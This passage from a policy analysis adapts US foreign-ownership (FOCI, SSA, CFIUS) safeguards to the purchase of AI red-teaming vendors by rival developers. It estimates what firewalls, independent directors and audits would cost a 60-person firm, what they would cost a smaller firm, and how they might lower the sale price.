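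| Alignment data or red-team results | A company tied to a hostile state | No sale | CFIUS, which can refer the deal to the President | Before closing |

The scheme has no row for model weights because vendors should work with weights only on the developer's servers. It also leaves out proxy agreements because most competitors would have little reason to buy a small testing firm without any say in its work, though one that wanted only the vendor's income might accept such an agreement.

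The third row is the closest to an SSA. In the FOCI system, the independent directors protect the government's secrets. Here, they would also decide whether the owner could see any customer's material, and they would need that customer's written consent to allow it. The owner would receive total revenue and costs but not a list of who ordered what. This would make the business harder to manage, because the owner couldn't easily judge whether the vendor relies too heavily on one customer.

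Enforcement is the weakest part. A private auditor could inspect the vendor only because the contract allowed it, and could not compel former employees to answer questions. Customers could threaten to leave and to claim the money held back from the purchase price. Both threats would work best on an owner that wanted the vendor to keep its outside customers. An owner that planned to use the vendor only for its own models might accept the loss.

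The deadlines would also slow sales. An auditor might need several weeks to check that the networks were separate, and some customers might leave in that time anyway. A vendor close to bankruptcy might not have that long. In that case, the customers' best protection would be to have kept the material on their own servers from the start.

### Costs for a 60-person firm

Suppose a competing developer buys a red-teaming firm with 60 employees and annual revenue of $18 million, under the protections in the scheme's third row. Each employee costs $220,000 a year, or about $110 an hour, including benefits and office space. The directors' fees match what many FOCI directors earn, but the other prices are rough assumptions.

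| Item | Assumption | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent directors | $50,000 each | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Security officer | One full-time employee | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Separate networks and office systems | Set-up, then maintenance | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Lawyers | The agreement and plans, then updates | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Outside audit | Once a year | $120,000 | $120,000 |
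| Employees' time | 20 hours each for training and logging contacts | $132,000 | $132,000 |
| Total | | $1,072,000 | $752,000 |

The protections would cost about 6 percent of revenue in the first year and 4 percent in later years, or about $4.1 million over five years, the usual length of an SSA. If four customers shared the cost equally, each would pay $188,000 a year from the second year on. That is a small amount for a large AI developer, but a small customer might prefer to find another vendor.

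The directors' fees are the easiest assumption to get wrong. An AI expert with other offers might ask for $200,000 a year, as much as some FOCI posts pay. At that rate, the annual total in later years would rise to about $1.2 million. A small firm could try to use fewer directors, which the Defense Security Service allowed if a company fully justified it. With one director and a quarter-time security officer, this firm would save $265,000 a year.

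The same rules would be much harder for a smaller firm to afford. A firm with 15 employees and the same revenue per person would earn $4.5 million. If the cost of employees' time fell in proportion to the firm's size but the other costs stayed the same, the protections would take nearly 15 percent of its revenue in later years. Several small vendors could share an auditor and perhaps a security officer, as long as that person didn't carry information between firms.

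A lower sale price could cost more than all the annual expenses of the protections. If the red-teaming firm would otherwise have sold for $60 million, a 14 percent drop like the one in the sale of LTV's missile division would cost its founders and investors more than $8 million. That is about twice the five-year cost of the protections. They might refuse the terms unless customers offered something in return, such as longer contracts or higher fees.
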